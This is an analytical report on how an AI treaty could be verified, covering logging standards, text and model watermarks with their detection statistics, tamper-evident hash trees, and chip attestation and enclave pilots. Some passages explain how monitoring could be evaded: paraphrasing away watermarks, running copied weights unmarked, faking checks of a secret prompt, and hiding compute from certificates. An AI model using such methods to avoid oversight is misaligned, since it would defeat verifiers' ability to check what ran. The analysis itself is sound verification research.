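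VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of both drafts from a German association of electrical engineers, describes what the international draft requires when something fails. The log must record the error code, its severity and the state of the system, followed by any retries, fallback measures and escalation to a person. It also includes user identities where privacy permits. These records would help an engineer repair the bank's agent, but they would be less useful to a treaty verifier, because a run may break a treaty without causing any errors.

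In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, entries about events should have timestamps and, where feasible, should be in the same order as the events. The draft requires traceability between events only if it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. In the bank's log, the model's recommendation and the safeguard's intervention fall in the same second. If the logging system stored them in the wrong order, an investigator might think the model had recommended the loan after the rule stopped it.

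The draft mostly leaves owners to decide how to protect their logs. The organisation "shall" identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality, and the draft lists checks for tampering among the steps that logging can include. The owner also chooses which events to log, based on risk. This discretion is sensible for owners who want accurate logs, and in a standard that has to suit both a chatbot and a lift. A treaty would have to remove most of it, because the owner would be the party being inspected.

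The European draft, from iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, is stricter in places. It ties the level of traceability to the harm a system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. Part 3 of the same series, also a draft, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN listed the public enquiry on part 3 as open until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

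Neither logging standard is known to have been published by late November 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in September. iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date for prEN 18229-1.

A published standard gains legal effect under the Act only after the European Commission reviews it, finds that it reflects the law accurately, and cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

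EN 18286, one of the standards for the Act, has completed this process. It covers quality management, the internal procedures by which a provider checks its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. If prEN 18229-1 appeared on schedule and the Commission again took three months to cite it, providers would have the cited text around the start of September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin.

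### The model a company keeps for itself

A treaty on frontier AI would probably have to cover models that the public never sees. A developer can use its newest model internally for months to write code, generate training data or carry out research, and might never release it.

The AI Act covers some internal use, because putting a system into service includes a company using its own system. The company in the example would need logs if it used its model to sort its own job applicants in Europe. Article 12 would not apply if it used the same weights to design its next model, because AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Article 2 also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which two rival governments would probably want a treaty to cover.

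Suppose that agents in a company's internal security test break into another firm's servers. If the log is complete, investigators can count the agents that were running and the messages and files they exchanged. The number that joined the attack is less certain, because it depends on whether an agent that only passed on a message counts.

Motive would be even harder to establish. Investigators would have to interpret what the agents wrote, and a model's explanation of its actions may be incomplete or wrong.

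Treaty verifiers would need to know which model ran inside the company, how much it ran and for what purpose. Here too, the log would help more with identifying the model and measuring its use than with establishing the purpose.

To identify the model, a verifier would need something to compare it with. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, whether a system was operating in line with the version on the market and within its intended purpose. An internal model has no version on the market, so a treaty could use declared checkpoints instead. The company would log the hash of the weights behind every internal use, and the verifier would compare each hash with those the company handed over during training. A hash that matched none of them would mean either an undeclared model or an undeclared change to a declared one.

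Daily token totals for each checkpoint would be enough to record volume, and they would reveal much less than the text of the prompts. But the verifier would need an independent figure to compare them with. Suppose the log shows 70 billion tokens for a day on which the cluster could have produced 216 billion. The verifier couldn't tell from the log whether the company had deleted entries or had few users that day and unusually long prompts, which take up computing time without adding to the output. The company's reports on how it divides its compute might narrow the possibilities, if the verifier had some way to check them.

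Purpose is the hardest to verify, because the company can enter whatever it likes in the purpose field. At 216 billion tokens a day, the cluster would need 23 days to produce the 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. If the company labelled those tokens "customer support" and spread them over a year, they would add about 14 billion tokens a day to the log, and the total might look like ordinary business. The verifier could ask to read a random sample of the outputs, since customer conversations would look different from training text, but this would expose what real customers had typed. Research is harder to classify, because an agent that speeds up a program may be cutting the cost of a released product or preparing the next training run, and the same code could serve both purposes.

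Logging works only if the model runs where the logging system can record it. At 2 bytes each, the model's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive. An employee could copy them to another cluster and run the model there without the company's log recording it.

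## Marking outputs and models so that their origin can be checked

A model's outputs circulate outside the company that keeps its logs, so an inspector who finds a suspicious document may have to work out which model wrote it from the document alone. Companies can make the model easier to identify by attaching a signed note to the file, embedding a statistical pattern in the content, or keeping a searchable store of the model's outputs.

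### Signed notes attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an industry standard for a signed note called a manifest. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about how the file was created and edited, what device captured it, and which content the manifest belongs to. Software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it. A hash usually links the manifest to the content, so changing a single pixel of an image breaks the match.

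The signature normally belongs to a company. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced the claim. It also describes an extra assertion through which a named person or organisation can document their own part in the work. If the company in the example generates an image for the bank's brochure, it signs the manifest and would then find it hard to deny that its system had handled the image. But the company also controls what its software writes in the assertions, so it could sign a manifest that names the wrong model.

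Anthropic already attaches these notes to image files that its Claude models produce, including PNGs and JPGs. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the note shows only that Claude made or processed the file. A screenshot copies the picture but not the note, and text pasted into an email has no place to store one.

### A pattern in the choice of words

For plain text, the mark has to be in the words themselves. When a model chooses a token, more than one candidate would often do. Anthropic gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue equally well with "grey" or "overcast". In the simplest kind of watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to select a favoured list from the vocabulary, then slightly raises the chance that the model picks from that list. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can reconstruct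 the list at each position and count how many tokens came from it.

Suppose a share g of words would fall on the list by chance, the detector examines T words, and n of them are on the list. The test statistic is

z = (n − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

The top line is the number of listed words beyond what chance would give. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in that number. With T = 200, g = 0.5 and n = 140, chance would put 100 words on the list, give or take about 7, so

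z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7.

A person writing a 200-word text without the key would use 140 or more words from the list about once in 130 million texts. A verifier who set the threshold at 140 could test a million unmarked texts and expect no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 117 would catch many more marked texts, but it would also flag about 1 per cent of unmarked ones, or 10,000 in a million. The verifier therefore has to decide whether false alarms or missed texts are worse.

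These figures assume that each word is an independent draw. If a phrase happens to match the key by chance, a text that uses the phrase 20 times repeats that match 20 times, and a detector that counts every repetition could wrongly flag the text as marked.

Length matters because z grows with the square root of T. If 70 per cent of the words are on the list, as in the example, a 50-word text gives a z of only 2.8. Detection also depends on the model having a real choice of words. If it had so little choice that only 52 per cent of the words were on the list, a 200-word text would give a z of 0.6, and it would take 20,000 words to reach 5.7.

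### Measured detection and error rates

SynthID-Text is the most widely used watermark. Google has built it into Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude models released after 2 August 2026. To choose each token, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, scores them using the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them. Vendors report using a setting in which any single response is as likely as it would be without the watermark, which protects quality but makes the watermark harder to detect.

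Outsiders cannot test the deployed systems, so Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector so that it would flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. It found 39 per cent of marked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token ones. In terms of the worked example, a 39 per cent detection rate corresponds to roughly 115 listed words in 200, far fewer than 140.

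The detector did little better than chance on code. Given a random pair of programs, one watermarked and one not, it would score the watermarked one higher about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs came out identical with and without the watermark. This is a problem for a treaty because a model that a company keeps for its own research is likely to write a lot of code.

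The deployed systems may do better. Nemecek and colleagues used English prompts and a detector that takes a plain average, while Google's release also includes a trained detector. Anthropic has promised a public tool for checking text but had not released one as of its August announcement.

False-alarm rates also need testing on real text, because the formula rests on simplifying assumptions. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes another text watermark, reports testing its detector on 1 million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. False alarms stayed in line with the rate the detector was set to allow when it gave more weight to tokens for which the model had several plausible options. A million passages are enough to check a rate of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 130 million. *ByteMark* (2026) recommends treating a positive result as evidence rather than proof, because wrongly attributing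 text to someone can harm them.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a model's version number, by using the message to choose the software's key or list. That would suit a treaty, but it adds another source of error because, as *XMark* (2026) points out, a decoder may read a message in text that contains none. Giving each model its own key can also produce false matches. If the company used a separate key for each of its 1,000 checkpoints and the verifier tried every key on one text, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per key would produce about ten false matches.

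Light editing usually leaves a watermark detectable, but Nemecek and colleagues report that paraphrasing weakens it substantially. In the worked example, replacing half the words at random would cut z from 5.7 to 2.8.

### A store of past outputs

A provider can also leave the output unchanged and store a fingerprint of it. To check a document later, the provider fingerprints it and searches for a match. For images and audio, the fingerprint can describe overall features that survive resizing or compression. Changing a single comma in a text changes its ordinary hash, so the provider would do better to hash many short overlapping passages.

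The company in the example, which generates 216 billion tokens a day, could store a 32-byte hash of the passage starting at each token. Six months of hashes would fill about 1,260 terabytes and cost about $25,000 a month to store at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. That is eight times the cost of storing the output text, so a company that is allowed to keep the text would probably search the text instead. The advantage of hashes is that nobody can read customers' words directly from them.

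A match is strong evidence that the model output the passage, because two different passages almost never share a hash. It doesn't prove that the model composed the passage, since a user could have asked the model to repeat it. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model didn't output the passage, because the company runs the store and could have deleted the entry or never made one.

### Marks in the model itself

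The software that picks a model's tokens adds output watermarks like SynthID-Text, so copying the weights doesn't copy the watermark. The employee who copied 400 gigabytes of weights onto a portable drive could run them with different software and produce text without the watermark. Developers can instead put a mark in the model.

To watermark the weights, the owner chooses a secret table of numbers and a message of, for example, 256 bits. During training, the software adjusts the weights so that multiplying them by the table gives results whose signs encode the message. An unrelated model would match about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. If a suspect model matched 230, the earlier formula would give a z of almost 13. Other owners train the model to give a set answer to a secret prompt, which lets them check for the mark without seeing the weights.

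A model fingerprint uses features the model already has, such as its weights or its answers to a chosen set of questions, so it doesn't require inserting anything.

Standards in this area focus more on definitions and tests than on methods for marking. TR 104 032, a technical report on the traceability of AI models from the European standards body ETSI, covers model watermarking as a way to protect ownership and verify where a model came from. The report is guidance and imposes no requirements. MPAI, an international group that writes standards for AI-based data coding, specifies how to evaluate neural network watermarks. Testers measure how much the watermark affects the model's performance, whether they can still read it after someone modifies the model, and how much computing it takes to insert and read.

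*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) combines the two approaches by changing a model's weights so that its text carries a pattern. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. It changes selected experts to make the model favour words on a secret list, so a stolen copy would produce marked text whatever software ran it.

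In tests on two models, OLMoE and DeepSeek, the detector wrongly flagged 0.0 and 0.3 per cent of the text from the unmarked versions. Each alarm threshold was based on about 1,000 texts per source, so the 1 per cent target depended on roughly the ten highest scores. Marking raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 11.6 to 16.0 per cent, and lowered scores on a programming test by 1.8 per cent on average. Scores on four other benchmarks fell by less than 1 per cent.

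A verifier might use such marks to check that a deployed model is the declared one or was derived from it. A verifier with access to the weights can identify an unchanged model by its hash, without a watermark. But even a single step of fine-tuning changes the hash, whereas a good watermark should survive it.

Developers designed these marks to let an honest owner catch a thief, but under a treaty the owner is the party under suspicion, and it holds the secret table. It could insert the declared model's message into an undeclared model for a small fraction of what that model cost to train. It could also put a filter in front of an undeclared model that recognises the secret prompt and returns the expected answer.

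Comparing the weights directly would be harder to fool. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, whereas the weights of two models trained from different random seeds aren't close. If the deployed weights are close to the declared checkpoint, the company almost certainly started from it. If they aren't, the model may still have been distilled from that checkpoint, since distillation copies no weights. The comparison also requires both sets of weights, which the company will want to protect.

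### What European and Chinese law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Outputs from before August need no mark. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026).

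The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026 and signed by about 190 organisations by the end of July, gives more detail. Its premise, according to Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, is that no single technique meets all four requirements. Signatories therefore generally need both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata, though the watermark alone is enough for free-form text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only existing technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Output fingerprints and logs can supplement the marking but can't replace it.

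Lawyers disagree about what the code requires for very short texts, such as the bank's email. In *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), Freshfields interprets the code as requiring no watermark below 200 tokens, while Gleiss Lutz says only that the reliability requirements are less strict.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. At present, someone checking a text of unknown origin would have to try each provider's tool in turn. The code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to connect these tools, for example through a shared detector or a public "signpost" in the content showing which tool to use.

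China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that sets the format of the labels. The Measures require visible labels in specified cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn users when they find one.

| | EU, Article 50(2) | EU code of practice (voluntary) | China's 2025 measures |
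|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Required, technique left open | Watermark, plus metadata where the format allows it | Label in the file's metadata |
| Information it must give | That AI generated or altered the content | The same | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content |
| Name and version of the model | Not required | Optional | Not required |
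| Digital signature | Not specified | Required for metadata | Not required |
| Watermark | Not specified | Required, with an exception for some closed systems and possibly for short text | Encouraged |

The Chinese label would be more useful to a verifier, because a provider could use its reference number to find the output in its log. But the label doesn't have to be signed, so someone could forge it. The European code calls for a mark that carries less information but is better protected. Neither set of rules requires the mark to identify the model's weights, so a treaty would have to add that. Both also deal mainly with content that could mislead the public, but models whose outputs the public never sees would matter at least as much for a treaty.

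### How much a treaty verifier could infer

Suppose a verifier has a 200-token text and thinks it equally likely that the declared model did or didn't write it. Nemecek and colleagues found that the detector flags 39 of every 100 marked texts of that length and 1 of every 100 unmarked ones. At those rates, a hit would raise the probability from 50 to about 98 per cent, but a miss would lower it only to 38 per cent, because the detector misses most marked texts that short.

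Even a hit means little if the verifier is searching many documents. If only one document in 1,000 came from the declared model, a search of a million documents would produce about 390 correct hits and 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 4 per cent of the hits would be correct.

The verifier has a much better test when it can query a service directly. If the company says the service runs its marked model, the verifier can request 20 separate answers of 200 tokens each. With a 0.61 chance of missing the mark in each answer, the detector would miss all 20 with probability 0.61^20, or about 1 in 20,000. Twenty misses would be strong evidence that the watermark was off or that the service was running a different model. For a text of unknown origin, a missing mark proves little, because the writer may have used an unmarked model or edited the mark away.

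Twenty watermark hits would confirm which key was used but not which model produced the outputs. The software that chooses the words adds the watermark, so the company could run an undeclared model with the same key. A hit supports the company's account of where an output came from, but the verifier would still need some way to examine the weights to confirm which model was used.

Rival governments would also have to agree on who runs the detector. With ordinary watermarks, anyone who holds the key can forge the mark as well as find it, so a state that received its rival's key could plant false evidence. If the company keeps the key and runs the test itself, it can lie about the result. The code of practice obliges signatories to sign their detection results on request, but a signed result can still be false. Nemecek and colleagues describe watermarks that avoid both problems by letting anyone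 check the mark with a public key that can't be used to forge it. They also point out that a company could secretly assign a separate key to each customer, which would allow the mark to be used to track people.

Watermarks could be most useful for checking what went into a declared training run, because there is so much data that even a faint pattern is detectable. If 51 per cent of 1 million sampled tokens were on a rival model's secret list, instead of the expected 50, the z-score would be 20, and the company would have to explain why its declaration didn't mention that model. The verifier would first have to run the same test on text written before such models existed, because ordinary language might use the listed tokens slightly more than half the time, which in a sample this large could look like a watermark. The test would also miss synthetic data that the company's own models generated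 with the watermark switched off.

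## Making records hard to alter unnoticed

A company can alter the training records, usage logs and past outputs it stores, which weakens them as evidence. Cryptography can't prevent such edits, but it can expose them to anyone who holds a short value that the company handed over earlier.

### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the new entry and the previous hash. In a typical rule, published by the small software project Ataraxia Labs, the program joins the previous hash to the text of the new event and hashes the result. The first event has no previous hash, so the program uses a string of 64 zeros instead.

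Suppose the bank in the earlier example deletes the entry showing that a loan officer changed the offer to €9,000. The hash of every later entry changes. An auditor who noted the latest hash before the deletion will find that it no longer matches.

Without the auditor's copy, the bank could delete the entry, recompute all the later hashes and present a consistent false log. How much a company can rewrite therefore depends on when it hands over its hashes. If it sends the verifier its latest hash every evening, the only entries it can falsify without being detected are those recorded since the previous evening.

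Hash chains are slow to check. To show that an early entry belongs to a chain of a billion entries, the company would have to supply a hash for nearly every later entry, about 32 gigabytes in total.

### One short value for a billion entries

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids most of that work. With eight checkpoints, the company hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then one, called the root. To prove that checkpoint 3 is in the tree, the company supplies the hash of checkpoint 4, the joint hash of 1 and 2, and the joint hash of 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with the hash of checkpoint 3 and checks whether the result equals the root.

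Eight entries need three hashes, and each doubling of the tree adds one more. The 1,000 checkpoints in the training example need 10, or 320 bytes. For a billion entries,

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9, so 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes.

The verifier needs to keep only the 32-byte root, and the company can reveal one entry without showing the others. If an entry is short, such as a lone token count, the verifier could work it out by hashing plausible numbers until one matched, so the company should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

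A root published at the end of a run proves little, because the company could have invented the whole record by then. In the example, the company saves a checkpoint every 50 minutes and could send a new root each time. A second kind of proof, also a few dozen hashes long, shows that the new tree contains all the old entries in the same order, with new ones added only at the end.

### Witnesses against double bookkeeping

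The company could still keep two trees and show one root to the treaty verifier and another to the EU's AI Office, and both trees would pass every test above. One safeguard is a transparency log, a tree run outside the company that accepts only additions. Independent organisations called witnesses sign the log's latest root after checking that it extends the last root they signed. Web browsers already rely on transparency logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

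If readers accept a root only when four of five witnesses have signed it, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to break their rule against signing both. If three signatures were enough, one dishonest witness could make the fraud possible. Under a treaty, each state might appoint two witnesses and a neutral country the fifth. The inspected state's witnesses couldn't deceive anybody on their own, but either state could stop the log by telling its witnesses not to sign.

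Two governments that trust no third party could keep linked records of their dealings themselves. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, builds on such a design. Each party keeps its own chain of records, and every exchange appears as a proposal in one chain and an agreement in the other. If one party deletes its half of an exchange, the other still has the matching half.

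### Getting the machine to vouch for the entry

If an engineer enters 8 trillion tokens for a run that used 10 trillion, the tree will preserve the wrong number. An ordinary signature doesn't help, because it only establishes the signer's identity. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) points out that a compromised computer can still present a valid certificate. Attestation tries to address this by having the hardware report which software is running.

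With secure boot, a chip powers up by running a small program that the manufacturer fixed in it permanently. That program checks the signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program does the same for the next, up to the operating system. Many machines also hash each program before running it and combine the result with the value in a protected register, using the same rule as a hash chain, so replacing any program changes the register's final value.

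The chip also holds a signing key that ordinary software can't read. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. The random number shows that the answer isn't a copy of an earlier one. The verifier then checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the register's value with the one approved software would produce.

Smith (2024), a presentation for the industry body Trusted Computing Group, lists separate roles for the machine that produces evidence, the endorser who vouches for the machine and the provider of the reference values. In ordinary business, a chip company could be both endorser and provider. For rivals, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides produce the reference values together by simulating how a compliant machine starts up, using technology that keeps the company's code confidential.

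Secure boot checks the software a machine starts with, but the machine's owner might still read or change its memory while a program runs. Confidential Computing encrypts that memory with keys held inside the processor. Even the machine's administrator should be unable to access the protected area, called an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, put the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 at under 5 per cent.

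### Workload certificates

With these features, chips could sign a workload certificate, which ties a set of weights to the code and data that produced them. A certificate for outputs would tie generated text to a model and its inputs. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version already exists as open-source software. In the running example, the workload certificate would contain hashes of the final weights, the training code and the data. Trusted software on the cluster could count the 10 trillion tokens itself.

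In this design, the company loads each job with a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration identifies the job as training or inference and gives the places in memory that will hold the weights and the data. The trusted software compares this with what the chips do. The file leaving the cluster at the end may not contain the real weights, because a company could hide them inside something that looks harmless. Traffic between chips can help identify them. During training, chips repeatedly pool their proposed changes to the weights, so the real weights should be involved in that exchange.

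The software could run these checks itself or sign a log for the verifier to examine later. The verifier could also run secret tests in an enclave that returns only a few bits, enough to show whether the declaration passed without exposing the company's code. Recognising weights and data that a company has disguised is an open research problem.

A company might also put a few uncertified chips in the cluster and pass data through them without recording it. Baker and colleagues propose that each certified chip check its neighbours' credentials, or that the processor in charge list every chip in the certificate.

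### Certificates that never reach the verifier

A company that trains a forbidden model can delete the certificate. To catch this, the chip could count the certificates it issues, using a counter that can only increase. If the chip signs a count of 41 and the verifier has received only 40 certificates, one is missing. The count has to include certificates still in preparation, or a company could keep a job out of the count by stopping it just before the end.

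Chips could instead keep the certificates in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and prove that they have stayed on. For example, the verifier could give each chip a password at start-up and ask for it back later.

The third option is to record the chip-hours used on each certificate and check that the total matches what the hardware could have done. The declared run takes up only about a tenth of the cluster's year, so the verifier would expect certificates, or evidence that chips were idle, for the rest.

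The fourth is offline licensing, in which chips slow down unless the verifier confirms that it has received their certificates. This would let the verifier slow down another country's computers, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the inspected party's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier could watch all communication with them but not refuse a request.

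All four depend on the trusted software running the whole time. Otherwise the company could restart the cluster without it, train for five weeks, and then restart with the software back in place. Manufacturers could remove the option to switch off secure boot, although attackers exploited flaws in earlier attempts. A counter could instead record every clock cycle that a chip runs without approved software, or the verifier could send challenges at random times.

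Standards for this are still new. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft released for public comment, treats attestation at launch as established but describes attestation during a run as "largely undefined".

### A common format for attested records

TRACE (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a published format for such records, designed for AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, introduced it in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. It mostly combines existing standards.

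| Standard | Its job in the record |
|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) | Defines who gives evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result |
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | Sets the format of the signed envelope |
| SLSA | Describes how the software was built |
| Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) | Anchors the record in a log that accepts only additions |
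| EAT Attestation Results (EAR) | Expresses the checking service's verdict |
| SPIFFE | Identifies the running program |
| SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.7 | List the model's components |

These parts are at different stages. The IETF has published RATS and EAT, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* adapts EAT for data-centre hardware. SCITT is a draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Hardjono, Fossati and Scarlata, 2026) is also a draft and supplies the vocabulary for the verdict.

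The sample record describes a payments agent on an AMD processor. It includes hashes of the model's weights and of the policy in force, with a note that the system was enforcing that policy. It labels the data "confidential" and gives the number of tool calls, three, and a hash of the transcript. To learn what the agent did in those calls, a verifier would need the transcript itself.

The sample has no field for the number of records the machine has issued, so a missing record would leave no gap. A treaty would have to add such a field. Channel Insider's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* points out that a record can show what ran and under what conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

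The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as OPAQUE's partners. AMD and Intel sell processors with the necessary features and Microsoft rents them out, so most of the backers stand to gain if customers demand such records. Neither the foundation nor OPAQUE (2026) reports an independent test. Both cite about 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show that anybody used the software or tried to break its security. Both announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine was later told that they had removed this from their statements.

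TRACE is at version 0.1, a developer preview, and future changes may break existing software. It anchors its records in its own public registry, a hash tree that accepts only additions. Logs of this kind can grow very large. The signature on TRACE's software package is entry number 1,803,839,626 in Sigstore, a separate transparency log for software signatures. A single tree of that size would need 31 hashes per proof, one more than a tree with a billion entries.

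### Pilots with enclaves

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested enclaves in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They wanted to evaluate a model without giving the institute the weights or Anthropic the test questions. For the test, Trask and colleagues replaced Anthropic's model with GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute's secret questions with five rows of a public biology dataset.

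Each side first saw a mock version of the other's material so that a researcher could write the test code. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The test used an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The hardware's key signed each layer of the system, and attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the signatures. The enclave then received the real files over an encrypted channel, ran the test, returned the result and shut down.

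With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the outside researcher or test a large cluster, where the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets.

In a second pilot, in August 2026, Google DeepMind let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unreleased prompts from Singapore and from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, report that the evaluators couldn't see the model's confidential weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft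 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test had not achieved this with confidential assets.

The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the company being tested also physically controlled the machines. That is acceptable for a voluntary evaluation, in which Google has little reason to attack its own hardware, but a party being inspected under a treaty might have a strong reason to do so.

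Neither pilot certified a training run. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes the closest work on training data, a project with OpenMined in which outsiders investigated a model's non-public training dataset without receiving the data. A treaty verifier could use similar queries to look for forbidden material, but would still need a certificate to know that the dataset was the one the company trained on.

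### Signed statements that are still false

Attestation improves the parts of a record that a machine can measure. Trusted software can count tokens, hash weights and list chips, so the company could no longer claim 8 trillion tokens for a 10-trillion-token run. But people still supply the labels. If the company names a file "licensed news articles" and fills it with a rival model's outputs, the chip will sign a correct hash of the file even though its name is false. Somebody also has to decide that data is "confidential" before the hardware signs that label.

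The verifier also has to trust whoever made the hardware. Suppose a Chinese inspector checks an American cluster of Nvidia chips. Nvidia, which is subject to American law, designed the chips and vouches for their keys. A manufacturer under pressure could sign for a chip that doesn't exist or build in a way to bypass the checks. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips in a Chinese cluster. Trask and colleagues note of the 2024 pilot that anyone could run the attestation service in place of Microsoft or Nvidia, but that users must trust whoever does. Even with a different service, users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

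### The security record in numbers

Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies. The root of trust is the part of a chip that all later checks depend on.

Later publications don't give a matching total for 2025 or 2026. Intel (2026) reports that, over 2023 to 2025 combined, AMD disclosed 77 per cent more flaws than Intel in Confidential Computing firmware (the software built into a chip) and seven times as many in root-of-trust firmware. Intel had earlier put the ratios for 2024 at 1.8 and 4.4, according to TechRadar's *Intel slams Nvidia and AMD*. Intel also counts ten flaws that outside researchers found in AMD processors released since the start of 2023, and one in its own processors from the same period.

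Intel is AMD's main competitor, and a company that looks harder for flaws or discloses more of them will report more. Intel's figures are therefore better evidence that these technologies keep failing than that one brand is safer.

*Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), also from Intel, reviews five hardware flaws in AMD products, at least three of which researchers found or disclosed in 2025. Their severity scores range from 3.2 to 7.2 out of 10. One affected chips dating back to 2006 and became public only in 2024. The flaw with the lowest score could let whoever controls the host machine take over a protected program. That low score may be reasonable for a business that trusts its cloud provider, but under a treaty the verifier suspects the party running the machine.

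Intel found 21 hardware vulnerabilities in its products in 2024, all through its own staff. Bryant presents this as a sign of good internal work, while Baker and colleagues take it as a sign that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Both could be right, but a foreign government would have little reason to rely on tests that only the manufacturer had performed. Nvidia, whose chips are used for much of the world's AI training, had no programme that rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws when Baker and colleagues wrote.

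iPhones provide some evidence that sustained effort makes secure boot harder to break. Breaking it was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years.

### Proposed remedies

Companies can fix many firmware flaws with an update and can revoke a stolen key, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 per chip, replacing the 10,000 chips in the example would cost $300 million, compared with $17 million for the training run. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

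They would therefore put the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip and publish its design so that outsiders can try to break it before it is manufactured. A simple design also makes it easier to prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, which is called formal verification. The software can be made smaller too. Linux has millions of lines of code, but some open-source hypervisors, which isolate tasks on the same machine from one another, have only tens of thousands.

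Inspectors could check that the manufacturer followed the design by taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning them under an electron microscope. If somebody had altered 100 of the 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting that sample would destroy $9 million worth of chips. A perfect match proves only that the chip follows its published design, so inspectors would also have to search the design for deliberate weaknesses.

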